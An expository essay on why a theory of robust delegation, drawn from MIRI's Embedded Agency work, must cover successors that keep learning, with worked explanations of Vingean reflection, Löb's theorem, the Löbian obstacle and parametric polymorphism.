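# Why a theory of robust delegation must cover agents that keep learning and outgrow their past selves

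## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Robust delegation is the problem of getting a more capable agent to reliably pursue one's own goals. An agent here is anything that picks actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The agent that hands over its goals is the initial agent, and the one that receives them is the successor. The successor can be a newly built machine, or the initial agent itself years later, after it has learned a great deal.

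The term "robust delegation" comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of what is still missing from the theory of rational agents. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI safety. They don't have a theory of robust delegation, but they say a good one would work however capable the successor becomes, even if the successor is the same agent after many years of learning.

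### Agents that live inside their world

The survey opens with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. His mind can hold the whole game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game. Most of the standard theory of rational choice describes somebody like Alexei.

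Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

That situation leads almost directly to delegation. The world is big, so Emmy may not be capable enough now to achieve her goals, and her way of thinking may be part of the problem. Because she is made of parts, she can address this by making tools, building another agent, or learning. These are worth the trouble only if the result is more capable than she is now, so she ends up relying on something that surpasses her. Alexei never gets into this position. He learns by crossing games off a list he held from the start, using a rule that never changes, so learning changes nothing about him except the list.

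### Three forms of one problem

Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party acts on another's behalf and the two differ in what they know or want. Robust delegation is an odd case because, in a sense, each agent has all the power. The initial agent decides exactly what the successor will look like, but the successor is far more intelligent.

Demski and Garrabrant describe three forms of delegation. In the first, a human tries to build an AI system that will help with the human's goals. In the second, an agent tries to ensure it can trust its own future selves. They call this the tiling problem, after a pattern that repeats across a floor. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them in its later selves. In the third, an AI system builds a successor more intelligent than itself and needs that successor to stay trustworthy. They regard this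 as a harder version of the second.

They also compare the problem to the succession of kings and, more generally, to founding organizations that are supposed to keep to their purpose over time. A king can choose and school his heir, but the heir will rule on matters the king never heard of, when the king is no longer there to object. The founders of a charity can write its statutes, but fifty years later the people running it may know much more about the field than the founders did and be running it mainly to keep it going. The analogy shows that the problem is old, but it understates the difficulty because heirs are not vastly more intelligent than kings.

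Delegation is hard for two reasons. First, an agent may not fully understand itself or its goals, and if it cannot specify exactly what it wants, it will struggle to guarantee that a successor will pursue it. Second, an agent delegates to avoid doing all the work itself, so the successor needs room to learn things the initial agent does not know and to use skills it lacks. The initial agent could easily trust a successor that only carried out steps worked out beforehand, but that successor would be of little use.

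The successor faces a problem too. It has to act in situations that the initial agent could not even understand, in pursuit of goals that it can see are inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler pursue the toddler's goals, when the child can appear to want nearly anything depending on how you phrase the question. Good intentions in the successor would therefore not be enough. Demski and Garrabrant write that malice is only part of the worry, because we do not yet know what it would mean for a successor not to be malicious. This is a reason to want a formal account as well as a list of precautions.

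### The wording of the requirement

Demski and Garrabrant write that an excellent theory of robust delegation "should be able to handle arbitrarily capable successors without throwing up ...". Their examples are a human or an AI system that builds an extraordinarily intelligent AI, and an agent that never stops learning and, after enough years, is far more intelligent than it was at the start. The web version, MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018), has "a really good formal account" where the paper has "an excellent" one. Both phrases describe an ideal, and Demski and Garrabrant do not claim that a theory which falls short of it is worthless.

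The sentence was added to the paper in a revision that MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page dates to August 2020. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* lists a more explicit focus on successors much smarter than their predecessors among the changes. Garrabrant had already made the underlying argument in *Robustness to Scale* (2018), where he wrote that the safety of an AI design should not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. He suggested imagining that the system actually maximized whatever it is optimizing for, and checking whether the design still looks acceptable. He expected capabilities to grow quickly and in large steps, so that the scaled-up case would really occur. He also accepted that people might have to use designs that fail this check, provided they know they are doing so.

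The word "error" here comes from programming, where a program throws an error when it receives an input it cannot process. In the requirement, the formal account corresponds to the program and the successor to the input, so an error means that the account becomes inconsistent, undefined or empty for some successor.

Another part of the same paper has a clean example of a breakdown. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants money. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To compare its options it still has to work out what would happen if it took the five. Let A be "I take the five" and B be some outcome. The usual formula for the probability of B given A is

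$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \wedge A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

because the agent gives A a probability of zero. The agent has not chosen badly. The formula simply has no value at the point where the agent needs one, and no amount of care in applying it will help.

The requirement allows a successor to make mistakes. Suppose a successor accepts a bet that pays $100 with probability 0.9 and costs $10 otherwise. The bet is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89 on average, but one time in ten the successor loses $10. If a theory gave the initial agent good reasons to trust this successor, those reasons were just as good when it lost. A rule that allowed no mistakes would exclude every agent the theory is about, because an embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to work from rough models of it.

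Demski and Garrabrant also describe an awkward intermediate case, an agent that chooses between the two bills by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time to search, it takes the five because it finds a proof that taking the ten would yield nothing. The proved statement is true, but only because the agent does not take the ten, and an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The formulas all have values and the logic is sound, yet the agent takes the wrong bill every time, however long it thinks. The agent followed the theory exactly, so the failure lies in the theory.

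Never throwing an error isn't enough, because a theory on which every successor deserves trust would never throw one either. To "handle" successors, a theory must give a verdict on each one, and that verdict must depend at least partly on whether the successor will serve the initial agent's goals.

### Why learning is part of it

Most discussions of delegation picture two agents, a builder and the thing it builds. In a comment under the original forum post of Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), Garrabrant worried that this picture makes the problem seem less basic than it is, because choosing a successor looks like something many agents could do without. Any agent has to make decisions and model the world, and any agent that lasts also has to keep optimizing for the same thing as it changes. Seen that way, robust delegation is as basic a problem as the other two.

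Garrabrant also argues that trusting a successor and trusting one's future self are the same problem. To an embedded agent, its future self is one more part of the environment that its present actions affect. Suppose an agent has two plans. In the first, it writes a program, Q, starts it on another machine and switches itself off. In the second, it keeps running and learning, and after thirty years its own code and memories have become identical to Q. The agent would need to know the same things about Q to trust it under either plan, because the fact that Q will be its future self is not evidence about what Q will do.

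People feel that changing themselves over time is different from making a clone and changing the clone. Garrabrant attributes this to the first being much easier for humans. That difference in ease depends on human bodies, and it may not apply to an AI system that can copy and edit its own code.

The equivalence means that the same question arises in both cases, but it may not be equally hard to answer in both. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent faces the problem of loading its values into a successor more directly when it constructs another agent than when it delegates to its future self. A builder also chooses its successor's design, whereas a learner chooses at most how it learns, and the rest depends on the world. If anything, this second difference makes the learner's position worse, because it has to trust a successor whose final form it did not choose.

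Alexei would have no such worry, because he can learn by Bayesian updating, the standard rule of probability theory for ruling out hypotheses. There is a classical argument that when an agent learns this way, its actions on Monday and on Tuesday will not work against each other. But the rule needs an agent large enough to hold detailed models of the ways the world might be. Embedded agents are too small for that, so they have to learn in some other way, and agents that do so, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "tend to get into wars with their future selves". Embedded agents learn routinely, and each time they do, they leave their goals to a slightly different agent.

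An agent that keeps learning can also pass a given level of capability without anyone deciding to build a more capable agent. So even if a builder decides never to build anything above that level, a theory that holds only up to it is not enough. Suppose an agent's capability starts at 1 and doubles every year, and its theory of trust holds up to 1,000. In its tenth year the agent reaches 1,024, and the theory no longer applies to it.

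The requirement concerns what a finished account should cover, so research could still start elsewhere. A theory of a single decision, by an agent that takes in some data, thinks and acts once, is surely easier to get than a theory of agents that change as they go, and it may well be right to work on it first. People understood a good deal about what cats want long before they knew anything about the evolution that produced cats. But there is reason to doubt that researchers can put learning off for long. An agent that cannot work out all the consequences of its own beliefs cannot count on getting any particular decision right. We can reasonably ask it to improve over time instead, and that is already a condition on how it learns.

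Later work builds the equivalence into its definitions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) distinguishes an agent-moment (an agent at the instant of a single decision) from an agent-over-time (a collection of agent-moments that we group under one identity). Trust is a relation between two agent-moments, a trustor and a trustee, which may or may not belong to the same agent-over-time. The same definition therefore covers an AI system and its later self, any two different agents, a human who relies on an AI, and an AI that leaves a human free to correct it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of his project, Demski notes that researchers usually imagine the predecessor and successor as one agent across time.

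The 2025 paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were certain. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), a follow-up called *Communication & Trust* drops that division and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to Emmy's situation, where anything she does might change her. According to the *Abram Demski* page for applicants to MATS, a research training programme, Demski now plans to study when one idealized learner, representing humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another, representing the progress of AI.

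### One theory for every level

"Arbitrarily capable" can hide a confusion between two claims:

1. For every level of capability, there is some theory that works at that level.
2. There is one theory that works at every level.

The second implies the first, but not the other way around. For example, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all of them.

The same gap appears in delegation. Suppose a successor of level n can tell situations apart by n yes-or-no features. The initial agent draws up a table with the right action for each of the 2ⁿ possible situations, and it trusts the successor if the successor's choices match the table. The table has 1,024 rows at level 10 and 1,048,576 at level 20. Every level has a table that works, so the first claim is true of tables, but the second is false. A successor of level 11 can tell apart two situations that share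 a row in the level-10 table, and if the right action differs between them, no single entry in that row can be correct for both.

Now suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers. The initial agent accepts the result if each number is at least as large as the one before it and the list still contains exactly the numbers it started with. This check works for a list of any length, however clever the sorting program is and whether or not anyone understands its method. If we ignore the program's other possible effects on its surroundings, this one rule covers every successor for this narrow task, so the second claim is not hopeless in principle. But sorting is easy because the initial agent can state the goal completely and recognize success, and most goals that matter in robust delegation lack both properties.

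The instruction "at level n, use table n" combines the tables into one theory only if the initial agent has a rule that produces the right table for any n, and a reason to believe in advance that the rule never fails. That rule would then be the single theory, and justifying it would establish the second claim. The tables also soon become too large for the agent that is supposed to consult them. At level 300, there are more rows than atoms in the observable universe. The initial agent would also have to know which level its successor had reached, which is difficult to judge from a lower level.

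The requirement is the second claim, that one theory must cover every level. Demski and Garrabrant refer to a single account and to unlimited successors, and their example of an agent that learns for years can only be read this way. Such an agent passes through many levels of capability in its lifetime. If it needed a new theory at each level, every change of theory would itself be a handover to a more capable self, and some theory would have to cover that handover.

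Five tests follow for any candidate theory:

- Trust without prediction: the initial agent can have good reason to trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee, which researchers call Vingean reflection.
- An endless line of successors: trust survives when each successor builds the next, despite the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far a consistent formal system can endorse the proofs of its equals.
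- Continued learning: the account still applies when the successor is the same agent after years of changing its mind.
- Bounded error: the cost of the successor's mistakes stays under a fixed limit as the steps multiply and its capability grows.
- A stable goal: the goal survives new concepts and strong optimization, despite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to come apart from its goal under pressure.

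## Stating trust without predicting the successor's actions

We must define trust before we can test a theory of it. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would rather not modify the other agent when given the opportunity. Trust is always relative to a set of possible modifications. For example, a founder who could overrule any single decision her director makes needs more confidence to leave him alone than a founder who could only dismiss him.

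This leaves open what would justify the trust. To prefer the successor as it is, the initial agent needs some idea of how well the successor will do. It could predict each action the successor will take, decide every response in advance, or rely on what it knows about how the successor reasons.

### Checking each action in advance

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that backward induction, the obvious way to evaluate a plan involving another agent, does not address the difficulty of delegating to a smarter successor. Backward induction starts from the end of the plan and works backwards, finding what the other agent would do at each point. If a parent agent could check this for its successor in every scenario, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way.

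Chess is the usual illustration, as in the entry *Vinge's Principle* from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So its programmers had to give up predicting its moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

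A reader of that entry objected that a person could run all of Deep Blue's computations by hand to get its exact moves. This is true, so the argument depends on how much time the person has. If a program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes, it examines 18 billion positions per move. A person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need about 570 years to predict one move. Someone who had that long for each move would play as well as the program. The reader concluded that the principle applies to Deep Blue only under time constraints, but an embedded agent is always under them. An agent trying to predict its later self has a further problem, because the later self will act on things the agent has not yet seen.

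The argument also fails in very simple domains. In noughts and crosses you can predict a perfect player, but only because you can play perfectly yourself.

The successor could instead propose each action and wait for approval, which is milder than requiring the initial agent to predict its actions. This gains nothing in a chess position with 20 legal moves, because an agent that could recognize the best move on sight could check all 20 and find it alone. Approval does help when there are too many options to check but a right answer is easy to recognize. For example, you can confirm the prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, even if you could never have found them. But approval requires the initial agent to be present, and an agent that has been learning for thirty years cannot submit its plans to its past self.

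### Fixing every response in advance

The initial agent could avoid having to predict the successor's actions by making all the decisions itself. It would write a policy, a complete list of what to do in each situation the successor might meet. Updateless decision theory (UDT) takes a similar approach, in which an agent gives the response it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. This is attractive because an earlier self and a later self that follow the same policy cannot work against each other.

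The problem is who has to write the list. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the space of possible responses to observations is much larger than the space of actions, and that the job of searching it falls to the smaller, earlier self. Suppose the successor will make 20 yes-or-no observations, which can come out in 1,048,576 ways, and then choose between two actions. A policy picks one of the two actions for each of these situations, so the number of policies is

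$$2^{2^{20}} = 2^{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which has 315,653 digits when written out. A successor that waited for its observations would have two actions to compare.

The initial agent can choose the response to each situation separately, without comparing whole policies, if the response in one situation doesn't affect the results in any other. This takes 1,048,576 comparisons, or about 17 minutes at a thousand a second. With 40 observations, it takes 35 years. Choosing separately doesn't work when situations interact. For example, if two copies of the successor see different things and have to meet at the same place, the right response for each depends on the other's response.

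Even an initial agent with unlimited patience would end up with a successor that chooses no better than whoever filled in the list. Demski and colleagues make a related criticism of their own simplest theorem, where a single calculation selects the whole policy. They say this leaves no two distinct decision points, so one agent is not really trusting another. Realistic agents have to do some new work when they face a situation.

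An agent could replace the whole list with one line, "In every situation, search for an hour and do whatever looks best." But it would then no longer know which responses it had chosen. Whether it should be happy with them depends entirely on how good the search is and what the search is for.

### Trusting the way the successor reasons

The Vingean principle is the idea that an agent has to reason about smarter successors abstractly, without working out all their actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named it in a 2013 paper for MIRI after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who met the problem in his fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, which the editor John Campbell rejected in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone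 else."

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares coined the term "Vingean reflection" for the kind of reasoning the principle calls for. In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they aim for an initial agent that reasons reliably about its future versions, even if those are far more intelligent than it is. Demski and Garrabrant turn this into the criterion that we need good reason to believe our later self will use its intelligence to pursue our goals, even though we cannot foresee its exact actions. People do this all the time. Before driving to a new city, you might plan the route but not each step, because you trust your future self to work out the rest.

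*Vingean reflection*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that Deep Blue's programmers also met the criterion. When they decided to run the program against Kasparov, they didn't know its moves or his replies, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. This gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and would reason effectively. The entry also gives the smaller example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. The player cannot know what those thoughts will be, but would not bother without some trust that their later self will not be aiming to lose.

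Trust of this kind can be exact. Suppose a safe opens with a four-digit code, and the code is the 1,000th to the 1,003rd digits of the product of two thousand-digit numbers painted on the door. The initial agent has one minute, which is too short for it to do the multiplication, so each of the 10,000 codes looks equally likely to it. Its successor is a program that does long multiplication very fast. If the initial agent has checked the simple proof that long multiplication works for every pair of numbers, and has checked that the program follows the method, it can be sure that the safe will open, though it still has no idea which code the successor will enter.

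The important words here are "for every". In the theory of tiling agents, according to Arbital, a successor's observations, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every action" or "there is an action". The initial agent never has to name a particular action. For a successor that checks its actions before it takes them, the argument for trust has two premises:

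1. For every action, if the successor takes it, the successor has first established that it serves the goal.
2. For every action, if the successor has established that it serves the goal, then it does serve the goal.

Together, these premises imply that everything the successor does will serve the goal. The initial agent can often confirm premise 1 by inspecting the design, for example by making sure that the motors stay off until the checking routine has approved an action. Premise 2 is the hard part for agents that rely on formal proof, although it looks like a formality, at least when the successor reasons in the same way as the initial agent.

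### Why classical decision theory cannot express the problem

In the standard theory of rational choice, a rational agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement, this framework fails to reflect the Vingean principle. It fails because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

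Soares and Fallenstein explain the assumption with a black box that has one input chute and two output chutes. Inside, a very complicated machine carries a ball from the input chute to one of the output chutes. Standard probability theory allows a reasoner to be unsure which machine is in the box, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner could have the full blueprint and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.

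A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, and its goals and evidence logically determine which action that is. So an initial agent that is logically omniscient, and knows that its future self will be rational, can already predict what its future self will do on any evidence it might receive (leaving ties aside). Demski and Garrabrant say that under logical omniscience, knowing that your future actions are rational is the same as knowing that you will follow one particular optimal policy, which you can predict. In the safe example, a logically omniscient agent would know the code as soon as it had read the door, so it would not need a successor that could multiply.

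Classical theory can describe a successor with more information. If the code were on a slip of paper that only the successor would read, an ordinary Bayesian agent could trust it to open the safe without knowing the code, because the agent could predict that the successor would enter whatever was on the slip. But the theory cannot describe a successor that has the same facts and works out more by thinking about them. That is a large part of what "more capable" means, so a theory that assumes logical omniscience leaves out much of the problem it was supposed to solve.

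Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors instead. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on proofs, but in 2015 they considered this the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. An agent can prove something about all of a program's outputs without computing any of them. Another approach is to keep probabilities and extend them to logical facts, so that an agent can assign a probability of 0.01% to each possible code for the safe. Logical inductors are the best-known attempt at this.

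### The view from the successor's side

In the chess and safe examples, everyone knows what the successor is supposed to achieve. Demski and Garrabrant next consider a successor that has to learn this. They start from Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as a formal model of cooperation between a human and a learning system. The system tries to help while still learning what the human wants. The toddler comparison comes from imagining yourself as the helper in this game and the toddler as the human.

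The toddler may be too irrational for you to see them as pursuing any goal. Or they may have a definite goal that makes no sense given how the world works. A child may want the moon to stop following the car, but the moon isn't following it. You could stop driving, draw the blind or explain about distances, and the wish doesn't determine which of these would grant it. Asking the toddler may not help either, because they may say no to "Shall we leave the park?" and yes to "Shall we go and see Grandma?" when both mean the same trip.

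The criterion for trust, that the successor applies its intelligence to *our goals*, has a definite meaning only if there is a fact about what our goals are. If the successor could interpret them in several ways, the initial agent doesn't know what to expect, even if it knows the successor is a superb reasoner. Competence is often easier to recognize than purpose. In Arbital's example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, we could infer that its makers were extremely intelligent without learning what they wanted it for.

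Supervision doesn't easily solve this problem. The helper has to be bigger, in some sense, than the person it helps to be more capable. But Demski and Garrabrant note that this seems to imply the person can't supervise it very well. For example, a toddler can object to an outcome they dislike but can't check whether an adult has understood them.

### Inputs the initial agent cannot supply

One can examine a proposed theory of trust by listing everything the initial agent must know before it can use the theory to decide whether to trust a successor. If the list includes the successor's action, the theory works only for successors whose actions the initial agent can already predict, and it could have done without those successors.

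Sometimes a theory's mathematics contains a hidden prediction of the successor's action. For instance, MIRI researchers developed reflective oracles so that Bayesian agents could form hypotheses about themselves and about agents like them. The oracles make this possible by letting a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski compares this to prophecy and says that trust results built on it would not solve the problem of Vingean reflection. This kind of computation does not seem to be available in our universe.

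Assigning a probability to each possible action is not enough to express trust either. Arbital's example is a chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is identical for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

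As far as the initial agent can tell, the multiplying program and a random guesser are each equally likely to enter any of the safe's 10,000 codes. The program's code always matches the correct one, so its chance of success is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. The guesser's code is independent of the correct one, so its chance is 10,000 × (1/10,000)² = 1/10,000. A theory that uses only the probabilities of the successor's actions can't distinguish the two. It must also include how those actions relate to the correct ones.

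Knowing the exact value of the successor's action is a less obvious requirement, and Demski and colleagues found it among the assumptions of their own strongest theorem. Their agent doesn't know which action its later self will choose, but its estimate of that action's value must be exactly right or too high. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation" of the Vingean principle.

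The initial agent can reasonably know something about the value. Suppose each option is worth somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely and the options independent. The best of *n* options is then worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. An initial agent that has time to examine 9 options can expect to get 90, and it can expect a successor that examines 99 to get 99. This gives it a good reason to delegate without examining any options. But if the best of the 99 options happens to be worth 99.8, the estimate of 99 is too low and the theorem's assumption fails. To rule this out, the initial agent would generally have to examine the options itself.

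*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, therefore allows the estimate to fall short by ε. If the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. The follow-up also gives conditions under which the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns. An initial agent can realistically supply an estimate with a known margin of error, but it could usually get the exact value only by doing the successor's work.

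## Testing trust based on proof over an endless line of successors

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To trust that successor, the agent has to accept that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced his 2013 paper with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky compares proofs with statistical tests. An agent that tests each change to its own code on sample problems runs a new risk of disaster with every change. With proofs, if the axioms are true, a thousand changes carry no more risk than one, which would suit an endless line of successors. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the obvious way to base trust on proof fails at the first successor.

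### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let T be the formal system that both agents use, meaning a list of axioms and the rules for deriving theorems from them. T has to include basic arithmetic, which makes it possible to encode sentences and proofs as numbers and so to express facts about T's own proofs. Write □φ for "T proves φ" and ⊢ for "proves". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

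In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself.

To see why, let φ be "it is safe to wipe the disk", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The usual methods for self-reference provide a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then it is safe to wipe the disk". The following are then all theorems of T:

1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. L ↔ (□L → φ). This is how we chose L.
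3. □L → (□□L → □φ). If T proves L, it also proves what L is equivalent to, so a proof of □L would yield a proof of φ.
4. □L → □□L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so if there is a proof of L, T can prove that there is one.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from lines 5 and 1.
7. L, because line 6 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
8. □L, because we have just proved L in T.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

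So it is safe to wipe the disk. The argument used no facts about disks, and it works for any sentence at all.

The initial agent wants to accept □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) for every action *a* its successor might take. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this for every action, then T proves that every action is safe, including the terrible ones. If T also proves □φ → φ when φ is "0 = 1", then T proves that 0 = 1 and, from that contradiction, anything else. A consistent agent therefore cannot accept in general that whatever an equally strong successor proves is true, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

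The obstacle arises even in a design that looks very cautious. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action and a clever but untrusted adviser. The adviser may suggest another action only if it supplies a proof in T that the action has at least as high an expected value as the default. The agent checks the proof and otherwise takes the default action. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its default, whatever the adviser suggests. The agent cannot use the same argument about a successor of the same design. If we add an axiom that allows it to, T proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which makes the default the worst possible policy.

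The Gödel machine has the same difficulty and a stranger one. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed it as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is better than staying as it is. But the machine can't prove that its own system is consistent, and an inconsistent machine could approve any policy, possibly even the best one by luck. So, as Fallenstein and Soares point out, it can't prove that any change is strictly better than staying the same.

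Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a more everyday case. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine was waiting for. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system and that the proof would pass a check, but it cannot act until it has gone through the proof line by line, so the assistant is not much help.

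A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* objected that the paradox arises only because MIRI requires agents to trust their successors over an unlimited number of generations. There would be no paradox if each agent instead accepted as an axiom whatever its predecessor proved. The commenter is right about the logic, and a successor can safely accept its ancestor's theorems. But the initial agent has to choose whether to hand over its goals before the successor exists, so the successor's trust in its predecessor doesn't help the initial agent decide.

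### Counting down through weaker systems

An agent can trust a successor whose system is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ now means "T₀ proves". T₂ adds the same axioms to T₁, with □ meaning "T₁ proves", and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because no system in the list has these axioms for its own proofs.

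An agent that uses T₇ can build a successor that uses T₆, which can build one that uses T₅. As Fallenstein and Soares note, the agent can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches T₀, where it can't justify another rewrite by this argument. In general, an agent that starts with T*ₙ* can justify a chain of at most *n* successors this way.

In their model an agent uses up levels quickly, because even staying unchanged is a decision about its next version, which it has to justify in the same way. An agent that starts at level 1,000,000 and uses one level per second reaches the bottom in less than 12 days. It could start much higher, since large numbers are easy to write down, but it would still reach the bottom eventually. Starting at an infinite level does not help. An agent whose system combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can trust a successor at any of these levels, but it has to pick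 one. If it picks level 10¹⁰⁰, the line has 10¹⁰⁰ further steps. Larger infinite levels only postpone the end, because there is no infinite descending sequence of them.

This is the clearest example of a bounded theory. For any finite number of successors, some starting level supports that many, but no starting level supports the endless line that is required.

The logic also gets weaker as the successors are supposed to get smarter, and the hydra game shows that this is a real loss of knowledge. In this game, the player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows back more and more copies of the damaged part. Surprisingly, every way of playing eventually kills it. Suppose T₀ is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For each particular height of hydra, T₀ proves that the player always wins, but it doesn't prove this for all heights at once. An agent at T₁ can prove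 that every hydra dies, because it knows that T₀ has a proof for each height and that whatever T₀ proves is true. Its successor at T₀ may be a million times faster, but it can only establish the result one height at a time.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered an endless line of agents, now numbered upward from 0, in which agent *n* uses a system Tₙ that vouches for Tₙ₊₁. In the plain version, the systems differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can prove that adding one to every number in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof. Since T₀ vouches for T₁, it also vouches for itself, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore inconsistent.

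In the repaired version, agent *n* accepts the next system's proofs only if *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard form of set theory. Each agent can check its own number, so as long as ZF is consistent, each agent can trust the next. No agent can prove that the check will succeed for every number, which blocks the argument that made the plain version collapse. All the systems contain the same basic arithmetic, so no successor is weaker than that arithmetic.

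Under this scheme, every agent in the line is certain that ordinary set theory contains a contradiction. Each agent can prove that its own system would be inconsistent if the check succeeded for every number, so it concludes that the check fails for some number, which means that set theory is contradictory. Mathematicians have no reason to believe this, and a builder wouldn't want an agent that did.

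Fallenstein found a better sequence in December 2013, one of the results in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Its systems prove only true statements, and the sequence is still endless. Agent *n* accepts the next system's proofs only for sentences saying that some condition holds at every time *t*, where a computer can check the condition for any given *t*. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". They also show that comparisons of total reward have this form, if rewards are computable and later ones count for less and less. Each system proves the next one consistent, but not the reverse, so the logic still gets weaker at each step, though no system is the weakest.

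They call this result "more promising" than the countdown, and I would agree on behalf of anyone who mainly wants to avoid harm.

The restriction excludes goals of the form "sooner or later, someone does X", which are the ones that are dangerous to pass down a line of successors.

The agent also has to prove some things about the world, for example that its action will install the successor it intends. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that such proofs are possible in worlds with a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure.

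### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other way round the obstacle lets every agent in the line use the same system. They called it parametric polymorphism. It adds one new symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number, and no axiom gives its value. Write □φ for "the new system proves φ". The new axiom, for every sentence φ, is

$$\kappa > 0 \to \bigl(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\bigr).$$

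If κ is not zero, then anything the system proves is true once you replace κ with κ − 1.

Suppose each agent acts only if it has proved that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. The initial agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and starts one step later. The successor will act only after proving that nothing will go wrong for κ steps from its own start, but from this the initial agent can conclude only that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps from that start. If the initial agent's own step is also safe, nothing will go wrong for κ steps from now, as its rule requires. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. The initial agent may therefore build the successor, which may build another in the same way.

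Löb's theorem causes no problem here because the agent can't prove that κ is greater than zero, so it never proves □φ → φ unconditionally.

If the original axioms are true, we can see from outside the system that its theorems hold for every value of κ, though the agents can't see this themselves. When κ is 0, the new axiom makes no claim, so it is trivially true, and everything the system proves is true as well. When κ is 1, the axiom requires only that the system's theorems hold for 0, which we have just shown, so the theorems hold for 1 too. The same step takes us from 1 to 2 and so on upwards. If an agent proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, it therefore follows that nothing will ever go wrong.

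This is a substantial gain over the countdown, because the line is endless and its members can be arbitrarily good at finding proofs. An agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ and can always build the next one. That was the reply to a reader of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* who thought the line must still be finite in effect, because some later agent would discover that κ had run out.

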